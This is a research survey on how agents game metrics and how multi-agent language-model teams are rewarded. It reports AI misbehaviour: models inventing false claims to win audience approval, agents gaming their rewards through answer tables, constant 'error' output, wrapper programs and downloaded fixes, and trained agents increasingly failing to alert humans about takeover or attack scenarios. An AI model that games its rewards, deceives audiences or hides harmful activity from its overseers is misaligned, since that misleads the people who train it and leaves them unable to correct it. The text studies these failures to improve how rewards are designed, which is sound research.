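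A coordination failure occurs when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Suppose two laboratories each have a budget of 10, and both benefit from whatever either of them discovers. They bid for time on a shared instrument, receive time in proportion to their bids, and spend the rest of their budgets on research. If both bid 1, each gets half the time and they have 18 left in total for research. If both bid 6, each still gets half the time, but they have only 8 left. A laboratory that tracks its share of the time sees 50% in both cases, and it sees an improvement whenever it outbids the other. Unlike the ten agents with their pool of credits, these laboratories have no conflict of interest, but they lose money for research because each pursues its share of the instrument instead of their common goal.

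In adversarial misalignment, an opponent exploits weaknesses in how another agent measures things. Suppose a buyer inspects 20 items and takes the one with the highest quality reading. Ten of them are worth 50, and their readings have a standard deviation of 1. To increase its sales, a dishonest supplier has added the other ten, which are worth only 30 but are so hard to inspect that their readings have a standard deviation of 20. If the errors are normally distributed, the buyer takes one of the poor items more than three times in four, and the winning reading tends to be higher when it does. Manheim's real example is Enron, which legally timed maintenance in the electricity network to move prices in its favour. A program set those prices by known rules, so the company could plan around them.

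In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent changes the evidence that goes into the metric, not the metric itself. Spoofing means fabricating evidence, for example by posting fake reviews or placing financial orders only to cancel them. Filtering means hiding true evidence. If 60 of a seller's 100 customers are satisfied, and the seller persuades 30 of the other 40 not to post a review, 86% of the reviews are positive and all of them are genuine. An agent that recommends sellers by their reviews still calculates its metric correctly, so checking the calculation would not reveal the manipulation.

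Goal co-option goes further, because the opponent controls a system that the other agent runs on or relies on. It can rewrite the agent's reward, intercept its output or alter the labels it learns from. Suppose an agent learns to sort job applications from a file that labels past ones as good or bad, and an outsider swaps some of the labels. The agent learns to match the file, so its measured accuracy can stay high while its decisions get worse. Someone would have to compare the file with an untouched copy to detect the tampering.

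Manheim calls the list conceptually complete but acknowledges limits. His examples mostly involve two parties, or several harmless ones, so larger groups may produce more specific failures. The list also leaves out systems that generate their own evidence. A program that predicts more crime in one district can send more police there, who then record more crime, which appears to confirm the prediction. His toy models show how each failure could happen, but not how often it does.

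### A fine that was followed by more lateness

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested a penalty for late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After counting late pick-ups for four weeks, the two economists introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, at six randomly chosen centres for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They removed the fine after twelve weeks and kept counting for four more. The other four centres never had a fine. Averaging their figures for each centre gives the following numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week.

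| Centres | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First weeks of the fine (5–8) | All weeks of the fine (5–16) | After its removal (17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled where there was a fine, and it didn't fall when the fine ended. Too low a weight cannot explain this, because in the formula J_i − λC_i, a small λ may fail to deter an agent but never makes the penalised behaviour more attractive. The fine must have changed something the formula holds fixed.

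Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations. Parents may have feared an unspecified punishment for frequent lateness, such as the exclusion of their child, and concluded from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The service was cheap compared with a babysitter, who earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. A third possibility is that one late parent adds little to the burden when others are late anyway, so the fine may have moved the parents from an equilibrium of punctuality to one of lateness. The data are not enough to show which explanation is right. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

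In 2005, the economics site Econlib quoted criticism of the study by the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who had looked into how the team collected its data. He complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reported a follow-up at ten centres over 18 weeks, this time with records for each family and the managers' consent for Rubinstein to call them. Lateness rose again at the six centres with a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. This makes a chance result less likely, but the follow-up is a short report by the same two researchers.

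An independent team, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), turned the study into a survey in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* and got the opposite result. They described the situation to participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked how they would behave. Participants expected to be late less often with a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers when the fine ended. The team notes that a survey is not a field experiment, and people may not predict their own lateness well. The Haifa result is therefore good evidence that a small fine can backfire, but weak evidence about how often fines do.

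### Workers who moved their income

*The AI Economist* (2020) simulated an economy in which a planner and a group of workers learned at the same time, much as in the later LOPT. The workers adapted to the tax rates, and the planner adapted the rates to the workers' behaviour, aiming to combine equality with productivity. The workers learned to pay less tax by shifting income from one tax period to another.

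Workers can lower their total tax by shifting income into one period when the tax rate falls as income rises. If a schedule takes 40% of the first 100 earned in each period and 10% of anything above that, a worker who earns 100 in each of two periods pays 80 in tax. A worker who earns nothing in one period and 200 in the other pays 50. The metric, income within a period, is meant to reflect what a worker can afford to pay, yet both workers can afford the same amount over the two periods. If the rates rose with income instead, workers would gain by evening out their earnings.

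Despite this gaming, the learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the alternatives, which included a standard framework from tax economics named after Emmanuel Saez. A 2021 follow-up with the same main title, *The AI Economist*, measured the product of equality and productivity. In one layout of the simulated world, the learned taxes beat the Saez taxes on this measure by over 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. In the 2020 experiments with human participants, however, the learned taxes only achieved a trade-off similar to that of the Saez taxes, although they did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. A planner trained with simulated workers learns to handle the tricks those workers find, but people may find others.

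### Messages tuned to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied language models that compete for approval. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: a sales pitch for a product, a campaign statement for a candidate, and a social media post about a news story. Training worked as follows:

1. The model received a factual source, such as a product description, and wrote two messages based on it.
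2. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, read both messages and chose one.
3. The model trained on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' comments.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per task, and used another model to check the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the results for text feedback. "Gain" is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

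| Task and harm | Qwen: gain | Qwen: harmful messages, before and after | Llama: gain | Llama: harmful messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9%, 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7%, 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7%, 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7%, 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8%, 5.5% |
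| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6%, 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Across both models and both versions of training, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78. The simulated readers saw the messages but not the sources, so they could not penalize invented details.

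The percentages in the paper's abstract make the changes look larger than they are. The reported 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about 32 more posts in 1,024. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs gains and harms that come from different models or training methods. Success and deception did not always increase together. Qwen misrepresented products more often but hardly sold more, while Llama won more readers on social media and spread less disinformation.

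Human readers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained one's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The gain in appeal carried over to people, though this check did not test whether the deception caused it. The experiment shows what happens when a model optimises for an audience, but not how rival models would respond to each other, because both competing messages came from the same model during training.

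### Telling gaming from other failures

A bad result under a metric can have at least four explanations. The agent may have gamed the metric. It may have made a trade-off that the designer would accept on seeing the full result. It may have made a mistake, or the designer may have set the penalty badly. The metric alone is rarely enough to tell which happened, so someone has to measure separately whether the purpose was met or change the conditions.

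| Explanation | What the metric shows | What a separate measure of the purpose shows | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | improvement | no improvement, or damage | Change how the metric works, and the behaviour changes with it. |
| Honest trade-off | improvement | overall improvement, with a loss somewhere | Show the affected people the whole result, and they accept it. |
| Mistake | no consistent improvement | damage | Give the agent better information, and the behaviour stops. |
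| Badly set penalty | the damage itself | the same damage | Change the weight, and both measures move together. |

The day-care centres belong in the last row. The count of late pick-ups measured the harm correctly and it rose, so the parents were not gaming it. Testing this case requires a large change in the fine, because removing a small fine had no effect.

Switching to a flat tax would help show why the simulated workers shift income between periods. They might have a good reason, such as better opportunities in one period than in another. Shifting income saves no tax under a flat rate, so if the workers stopped, the tax was their reason, and if they continued, they probably had a better one. A similar test occurred naturally when hospitals brought in extra emergency staff only during the weeks when the government measured waiting times.

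The main alternative explanation for the false statements in *Moloch's Bargain* is that they were mistakes, since both models made some false statements before they were trained on audience approval. The comparison with the untrained models is evidence that training made a difference. That evidence would be stronger with a third group of models trained on randomly chosen messages, because any further training might make a small model less accurate. It would also help to know whether messages with false claims won more often than truthful ones about the same product.

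Whether the false sales pitches count as gaming depends on whose purpose the metric is meant to serve. A seller who wants only to sell more gets what it wants from a pitch that deceives buyers. The harm to buyers is an externality, and El and Zou note that economists would call this a market failure. If a shopping site used the same audience choices to find the most helpful descriptions, inventing a silicone case would be gaming the metric. The message and the votes would be the same in both cases, but the seller's reward would need a penalty for deception, while the site would need a better metric.

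Some behaviour is easier to classify. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort the ways in which language models exploit a reward into four levels:

- surface features that evaluators tend to like, such as length or flattery
- shortcuts that reach an acceptable answer without the work, such as invented reasoning
- the known biases of the model or person who judges the answer
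- the surroundings, such as the tests or logs that produce the score

A long answer could be gaming, a mistake or an honest attempt to be thorough. An agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes raises its score without fixing the program, which is hard to explain as anything but gaming.

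## Penalties and shared rewards in teams of language models

A shared reward gives every agent a reason to help the others, but agents can be slow to learn from it. Several developers have trained teams of language models on a shared reward, usually with a few penalties or bonuses added.

### A team reward with a charge for tokens

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of four copies of a small language model. The copies had no leader and no assigned roles. Each worked on its own copy of the task and knew nothing of the others' work except what they chose to tell it in messages. Each could generate about 8,000 tokens, including its reasoning and its messages. All four received the same reward:

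R = S(1 − λu)

S is 1 if at least one member reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. The variable u is the share of its token allowance that the team uses, and the penalty weight λ is 0.25. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875, and one that succeeds with all of it earns 0.75. A team that fails earns 0, however many tokens it uses.

The formula penalizes only successful teams for the allowance they use, so trying is better than giving up whenever a team has any chance of success. If it penalized failures too, the reward would be S − λu, and a failing team would gain by quitting early. A team that needed its whole allowance would do better to give up at once whenever its chance of success was below 25%. In one of the two tasks, teams at the start of training succeeded in only about 3% of attempts and used roughly a third of their allowance. Their average reward would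 have been about −0.05, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so they might first have learned to stop trying.

The reward depends on the team's best result, not the sum or average of its members' results. A sum would reward a larger team merely for its size. If the reward were an average, each agent would be rewarded for being right itself, and Jha and colleagues expect that agents would then solve the problem separately and argue about whose answer to adopt.

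### When the team reward matters

In the number task, each of the four agents received a private number from 1 to 99, and the team had to list the numbers in ascending order. Sorting four numbers is easy, so success depended on sharing them. In the maze task, the agents searched 391 rooms for a single exit. Any agent could find it alone, but agents that divided the maze could avoid searching the same rooms.

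Jha and colleagues also trained teams with individual rewards. These agents could still send messages, but each earned a reward only if its own list was correct or if it reached the exit itself.

| Training | Success in the number task | Success in the maze task |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 85% |
| Team reward | 93% | 90% |
| Individual reward | 13% | 91% |
| Team reward, no messages | not tested | 70% |

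Individual rewards turn the number task into a social dilemma. An agent's number is useful only to the others, so sending it earns the sender nothing. As training went on, more agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent theirs. Under the team reward, an agent gains whenever any teammate submits the right list. By the end of training, about 80% of teams with this reward had settled on one announcement from each member.

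In the maze, the difference in results between the two rewards was not statistically significant. The paper's explanation is that any agent can reach the exit alone, so its teammates' reports help it earn its own reward. That explains why an agent would read messages, but not why it would send them. The search ended as soon as one agent got out, so an individually rewarded agent that reported a dead end was helping a rival. Unlike the agents in the number task, the maze agents had first trained on scripted demonstrations in which explorers told each other where they had been. After this they already succeeded 85% of the time, and the later training may have been too short for them to unlearn the habit of reporting.

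A team is useful only if it beats the same number of agents working separately. Four agents trained alone had a success rate of 80%, counting a success if any of them found the exit. The four-agent team did nine percentage points better, but this difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the team's lead of about seven points was significant.

The number task gets harder as the team grows. If each message gets through and is correctly recorded 95% of the time, an agent collects all the other members' numbers 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen. Teams trained with four members still clearly outperformed the alternatives when expanded to as many as twelve, but every method performed poorly with sixteen.

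The experiment covers two tasks, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and one training run per condition. The six random seeds for each figure vary only the evaluation, so the significance tests do not measure how much results would differ between training runs. The 80-point gap in the number task is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but the one-point gap in the maze could easily reverse in another.

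### How a penalty can cancel out

Developers of language models often train them by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Jha and colleagues sampled eight team attempts at each problem and calculated an advantage for each attempt g:

A_g = (R_g − R̄)/σ

R̄ is the mean of the eight rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes everything the team wrote more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

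If a designer deducts the same amount from all eight rewards, the mean falls by that amount and σ stays the same, so the advantages do not change. Suppose the designer penalizes each team 0.1 per member. Every team has four members, so every reward falls by 0.4, and the model learns what it would have learned without the penalty.

That penalty was unavoidable, so it could not have changed the best policy under any training method. But the comparison can also cancel a penalty on something the agents could avoid. Suppose the designer deducts 0.5 from any team that sends a redundant message, and all eight teams send one. The deduction cancels, and the model learns nothing from it. If one team does not send a redundant message, it avoids the deduction, and the penalty starts to affect training. A penalty therefore affects only behaviour that varies between attempts, and raising its weight does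 not help if the model never tries the alternative.

Dividing by σ also means that a small penalty can have a large effect. When all eight teams succeed, their rewards differ only in the token charge, and

A_g = −(u_g − ū)/σ_u

where ū and σ_u are the mean and standard deviation of the shares of the allowance they used. The penalty weight λ has disappeared. Suppose seven teams use 50% of their allowance and one uses 40%. The cheaper team earns 0.9 and the others 0.875, yet its advantage is as large as that of a single successful team among seven failures. Within such a group, a λ of 0.025 would have the same effect as 0.25.

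The weight still matters in groups that contain both successes and failures, because it determines how far a success that used many tokens scores below one that used few. As training raises the success rate, mixed groups become rarer. At a success rate of 93%, more than half of all groups would contain only successes if attempts succeeded independently. The pressure to save tokens therefore grows during training even if the weight stays the same.

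The same division makes a penalty on failures more harmful. Under the actual formula, when all eight teams fail, all rewards are 0 and the group has no effect on training. With a penalty on failures, the rewards would differ slightly, and training could reinforce the failure with the smallest penalty as strongly as a real success.

### Four team rewards compared

Other developers have added different terms to the team's result. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team's technical report on a model from the company Moonshot, introduces Agent Swarm, a system in which one model, the orchestrator, divides a task among sub-agents that work at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which a lead agent creates teammates that edit the same files, message each other and share a task list. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter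 model to run small organisations in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists.

| System | Main reward | Bonuses | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| s³ | success of the best member | none | tokens, charged only on success |
| Kimi K2.5 | result of the task | starting sub-agents; finishing subtasks | none |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | result of the team | collaboration | latency, the time taken |
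| Avalon-M1 | total reward earned by all members | none | faulty tool calls; hiring fewer specialists than allowed |

Kimi's reward has the form

R = r_task + w₁r_parallel + w₂r_finish

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two bonuses. Kimi explains on its website that an orchestrator tends to fall back on doing everything with a single agent. The bonus r_parallel pays it for starting sub-agents, so that it tries parallel work. The bonus r_finish pays for subtasks that sub-agents complete. Both weights fall to zero during training.

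Suppose a single agent completes a task 90% of the time, while an orchestrator that is still learning to divide the task succeeds 80% of the time. With a bonus of 0.2 for parallel work, dividing the task scores 1.0 on average and working alone scores 0.9, so training favours dividing it. If the orchestrator's success rate rises to 95% with practice, dividing the task still scores higher after the bonus is removed. If its success rate stays at 80%, working alone scores higher once the bonus falls below 0.1. Unlike a potential-based shaping bonus, Kimi's bonuses temporarily change which policy is best.

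If every attempt uses sub-agents by the time the bonus weights fade to zero, there are no single-agent attempts left for comparison, even if a single agent would have done better. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tested models as orchestrators, found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but Gemini-3-flash, which ran a moderate number, gained the most efficiency from parallel work. This would be consistent with Kimi K2.5 keeping a habit from training, though the models differ in many other ways.

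Avalon-M1's penalty for under-hiring has much the same purpose as Kimi's bonus for parallel work. The penalty is proportional to the number of unfilled posts, and its weight depends on the type of task. If all sixteen attempts in a group have a budget of eight specialists and hire three, they receive the same penalty, so it cancels out and the CEO learns nothing about hiring from it. If some attempts hire more, their smaller penalty gives them an advantage over the others.

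Organisations did better than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, but adding specialists did not always help. On one set of hard programming tasks, Avalon-M1 solved 28% as a single agent, 35% with a budget of two specialists and 24% with a budget of eight. A penalty on unfilled posts gives the CEO an incentive to hire even when additional specialists hinder the work. Zarov and colleagues did not test how much of the drop came from the penalty.

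The other Avalon-M1 penalties are 0.1 for each token of a turn that contains a malformed tool call and 0.05 for each token of a step in which a tool call produces an error. The organisation's reward is the sum of what all its agents earn, so one member's mistake would lower every member's reward, although the training software can also attach a reward to a single turn. *JADE* (2026), which trains a planner and several executors, separates shared rewards from individual penalties. All agents share a reward for the result minus the cost of reaching it, but only the agent that breaks the required format loses 1. A program can tell which agent wrote a badly formatted plan, so the designer can assign this penalty without working out what each agent contributed to the result.

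That calculation is harder for the result itself. s³ and Avalon-M1 do not attempt it and give every agent the same advantage. According to Zarov and colleagues, Kimi avoids the problem by training only the orchestrator and leaving the sub-agents unchanged. Difference rewards would require estimating, for each agent, how a long conversation would have gone without it.

### Charging for tokens or for time

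Zarov and colleagues say that DeepSeek adds a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty to the team's reward. A time penalty can favour sharing a job among the team, while a token penalty can favour giving it to one member. Suppose a finished job earns a reward of 1. One member can finish it alone in 60 minutes with 60,000 tokens, or all four members can finish it in 20 minutes with 80,000 tokens in total.

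| Rule | One member works | Four members work |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 0.25 per 100,000 tokens | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Charge of 0.25 per 100 minutes | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| No charge, stop after 30 minutes | 0.50 | 1 |
| No charge, stop after 90 minutes | 1 | 1 |

The token penalty, which resembles the one in s³, favours a single worker because coordination uses extra tokens. The time penalty favours a team and encourages agents to work in parallel. It does not depend on the number of agents, so starting a sub-agent that sits idle earns no reward.

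Avalon-M1 uses a time limit, as in the last two rows. The limit rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end, and attempts earned partial credit for whatever they had completed when time ran out. A limit rewards speed only if slower attempts would run out of time. Two organisations that finish with the same result before the limit receive the same reward, even if one took half as long.

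Designers can also penalize communication directly. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) combines rewards for quality and speed with penalties for unsafe actions and for poor coordination, such as redundant turns, overlong messages and conflicts that reopen settled decisions. The coordination penalty is heaviest early in training, to discourage excessive communication, and becomes lighter once the agents keep their messages short. Removing it slowed learning. But this penalty would also apply to an agent that has to reopen a settled decision because it found a mistake.

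These systems may not represent what the largest developers do. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic have described products that run many agents in parallel, but in the public material Zhang reviewed, they have not disclosed whether they train the agents to coordinate.

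### Idle agents, useless sub-agents and padded messages

When a team shares a reward, an agent that does nothing still receives the reward whenever its teammates succeed. Researchers call such an agent a lazy agent. The token penalty in s³ might seem to make the problem worse, since an idle agent saves tokens and so raises the reward of a successful team.

If one agent is certain to solve a problem, though, the other three should stay idle to save tokens. In the maze, a single agent trained alone succeeded about 39% of the time by the end of training, while at least one of four such agents succeeded 80% of the time on new mazes. Under the s³ formula, a lone searcher would average at most 0.39. Four searchers would average at least 0.60 even if they always used their whole allowance, so the team would score higher with all four searching.

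In the number task, an idle agent makes the whole team fail. Early in training with the team reward, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number, but by the end, every member took part in most teams. Agents learned to be silent when they were rewarded individually. The team reward reduced idleness in this experiment, but the result could differ in a larger team where one missing member hardly matters.

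Whole organisations can also learn to do nothing. In some of Avalon-M1's tasks, such as trading, an organisation can lose as well as gain. Suppose twelve of sixteen attempts lose 10 each and the other four make no trades. The average is −7.5, so the four inactive attempts score above average at 0, and training would make inactivity more likely. In several such tasks, Zarov and colleagues discarded attempts that earned no reward to avoid teaching inactivity.

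Bonuses for activity have the opposite fault. Kimi warns that an orchestrator can earn the bonus for parallel work by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully, which it calls spurious parallelism. The bonus for finished subtasks is meant to prevent this, but an orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks that are sure to be finished. Gradually reducing the bonus weights to zero limits this problem, because useless subtasks then earn nothing. DeepSeek's collaboration bonus could be gamed similarly if it counted messages or teammates instead of their contributions.

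The evidence on padded messages is weaker. The s³ teams in the number task repeated their announcements at first, but cut back to about one per agent as training went on. When Jha and colleagues trained a team to imitate everything that successful teams had written, it copied their redundant messages too. It sent more messages than the s³ teams and succeeded only 35% of the time. None of these agents was rewarded for sending messages, so the repetition was waste rather than gaming, though the same behaviour would be gaming if a designer rewarded each message.

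Some of Avalon-M1's training tasks gave higher rewards for more tool calls, so an agent could raise its score by making calls it did not need. In an appendix on reward hacking, Zarov and colleagues group these tasks with games in which passive or losing play scored as highly as active or winning play. They corrected faults of this kind in 11 task environments.

### Reward hacks in Avalon-M1

Avalon-M1 trained in 147 environments, each a family of related tasks with its own scoring program. Zarov and colleagues audited its attempts every one to three days and made 305 corrections in 114 environments. Many fixed crashes or grading errors. The following categories cover ways to earn a reward without doing the work, and one environment can appear in several.

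| Fault | What an agent could do | Environments corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked references | read the answer or the names of hidden tests in feedback | 60 |
| Constant answers | give the same answer every time and still score well | 16 |
| Delegation | have an existing program do the work | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | find the solution in the project's history or online | 14 |
| Faulty reward design | score through needless or passive actions | 11 |
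| Lookup tables | store the expected outputs in advance | 2 |

These figures count environments with a fault, but the audits also found many agents that had exploited one. One organisation that had to write a database server in the programming language Rust submitted a short Rust program that started a server written in Python. Another environment asked for an interpreter for WebAssembly programs. So many of the test programs were supposed to fail that an interpreter that printed "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score. Of 225 attempts, 53 ended with exactly that score.

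The most elaborate hack occurred in a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. The organisation had access to an existing compiler, which it needed for part of the job. One agent used this compiler to compute the results for all the public test programs and stored them in a table. The scoring program renamed variables and changed the spacing in the tests to prevent such tables from working. But the agent's table ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs. The hack scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

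Agents often found another shortcut after losing one. In a set of software repair tasks, agents had found the fix in the project's recorded history. After the team removed that history, one audit found that agents downloaded the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Training on these scores would strongly favor downloading the answer.

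A single agent could have found most of these hacks, so they do not show that teams are more prone to hacking. But when the reward is shared and one specialist copies a solution, training also reinforces everything its teammates wrote in that attempt, including honest work that contributed nothing. A teammate also gains nothing by objecting, because an honest attempt would lower its own reward too. During training, the share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Reviews can catch bugs that would lower the score, but the reward gives reviewers no reason to stop a hack that raises it.

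### Cooperation and reporting outside the training tasks

Zarov and colleagues also tested Avalon-M1 agents in situations that differed from their training, at ten stages between training steps 50 and 200. In one game, each agent decided how much of its money to put into a fund that benefited the whole group. Contributions averaged 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to just over 50% by the end. When the agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

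In a Stag Hunt with eight agents, the hunt succeeded only if at least six chose the stag, while choosing the hare guaranteed a smaller payoff. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but they did not become more openly selfish. Training on a shared reward had not taught them to count on others in a game where each had its own payoff.

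Three other scenarios tested whether agents would refuse to do harm and whether they would tell a human about it. In the takeover scenario, the agents could remove a human committee's control over them. In the safety-report scenario, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified report on a product. In the cyberattack scenario, other agents pressed the agents being tested to join an attack during an evaluation. No agent took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage, but reporting to a human was much less stable.

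| Scenario and who reported | Step 50 | Steps 165–170 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover: groups reporting to an inspector | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Safety report: engineers reporting to the regulator | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |
| Cyberattack: groups reporting to the evaluation team | 77% | 0–3% | 0% |

The fall lasted in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the safety-report scenario, reporting was back at 68% by step 190 but then dropped again, and the change between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant. At most stages, nearly all groups in the cyberattack scenario still considered alerting the evaluation team, so the fall there was not simply a failure to notice the problem.

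Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for telling anyone outside the organisation, but they did not isolate the cause. Their suggestion is plausible because a report takes time and earns nothing, but it does not explain why reporting recovered in the safety-report scenario, where the reward was the same. The decline may also have little to do with sharing a reward. The researchers did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computing, so they can't rule out that a model trained alone would have stopped reporting too.

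The scenarios draw on a real incident. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face in July. Zarov and colleagues, citing METR and OpenAI, say that none of the agents alerted a human. Zarov's team plans to reward external reporting in later training runs. If reporting then held steady, the earlier lack of such a reward would become a more likely explanation, but testing whether the shared reward played a part would still require a model trained alone.

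## Ways to make a metric harder to game

Avalon-M1's developers kept correcting its training environments, but agents that lost one shortcut often found another. A designer who cannot find every fault in a metric can still try to limit the damage from those that remain.

### Replacing a penalty with a limit

Osei trained a cleaning robot to move around a grid of 25 cells with four pieces of dirt and one bin. The true objective is the number of pieces the robot delivers to the bin. The proxy reward is its sensor's count, so it starts at 20 and can reach 24. The robot can raise this count without delivering any dirt, either by hiding it under a rug or by picking it up and keeping it.

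After 500 training episodes on the sensor's count, the robot finished with a count of 23 but delivered nothing. Osei trained another robot for 800 episodes with a penalty of 2 for each piece it hid and each piece it still carried at the end. This robot also reached a count of 23, but it delivered two pieces and hid none.

That charge is a penalty, not a limit. Osei did not train a robot with a limit, but worked out what one would guarantee. By the end of an episode, the robot has delivered, hidden or kept hold of every piece that the sensor no longer sees, so

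gain in the sensor's count = pieces delivered + pieces hidden or still carried

If a limit caps the last term at K, deliveries can fall short of the sensor's gain by at most K in every episode, not just on average. To enforce K = 0, a program would have to block the hiding action and stop the robot from picking up dirt too late to reach the bin. A robot that does nothing would still satisfy the limit, because its gain and its deliveries are both zero.

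The penalty may not fully explain the two deliveries. Osei also supplied 20 episodes of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote these demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the robot trained on the sensor alone. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that the penalised robot abandoned no dirt but received a penalty for one piece, which it must still have been carrying because it hid none. For the other robot, the paper reports a gain of 2, although the increase from 20 to 23 is 3. Both robots trained on a single layout.

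A limit also protects only against the tricks the designer has listed. If the robot could push dirt off the grid, the sensor's count would rise and Osei's equation would no longer hold. *Correlated Proxies* objects more generally that constraints shift the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints.

### Combining several rewards

A designer who distrusts one metric may add others, for example by rewarding a language model for brief answers as well as correct ones. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining rewards can ruin performance on the main task even when each reward measures something worth having.

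In one example from Li and colleagues, a model can either guess an answer or work it out. A guess is always brief and is right 10% of the time. A worked answer is right 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. If the model gets 1 point for being right and 1 for being brief, guessing scores 1.10 on average and working scores 1.01, so training favours guessing. Li and colleagues prove that, in this simplified setting, the model ends up guessing regardless of what it did at first. The result holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives a higher score for one success than for none, and never lowers the score for a further success.

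Giving brevity a lower weight can favor working over guessing. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, working earns 0.83 and guessing earns 0.19. But the lower weight can cancel out under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt relative to its group, as s³ does. If all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong and only one is brief, the brief attempt has an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 1, so on such problems the model learns only to be brief.

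Like a sum of agents' payoffs, a sum of rewards also depends on their units. A method called MO-GRPO removes this dependence by normalising each reward before adding:

A_i = Σ_k (r_ik − r̄_k)/s_k

Here r_ik is the score of attempt i on reward k, and r̄_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of that reward across the group. This normalization gives each reward a comparable influence, whatever its units. But multiplying a reward by a weight beforehand also multiplies its standard deviation, so the weight cancels. Comparable influence is a poor choice if one reward matters much more than the others.

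Li and colleagues tested these methods on mathematics problems. In one test, answers under 200 tokens earned extra reward. In another, any negative answer earned it, to imitate a grading fault, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows how many problems a 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Solved in the brevity test | Average tokens in the brevity test | Solved in the negative-answer test |
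|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% |
| Correctness alone | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% |
| Constraint with a Lagrange multiplier | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% |
| Additional reward only for correct answers | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

Normalising made the units comparable but did not settle which reward should take priority. The unequal weights worked in the negative-answer test, but a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, solved only 4.0% of the problems under the same weights. Lowering the weight of the additional reward delayed the smaller model's collapse but did not prevent it.

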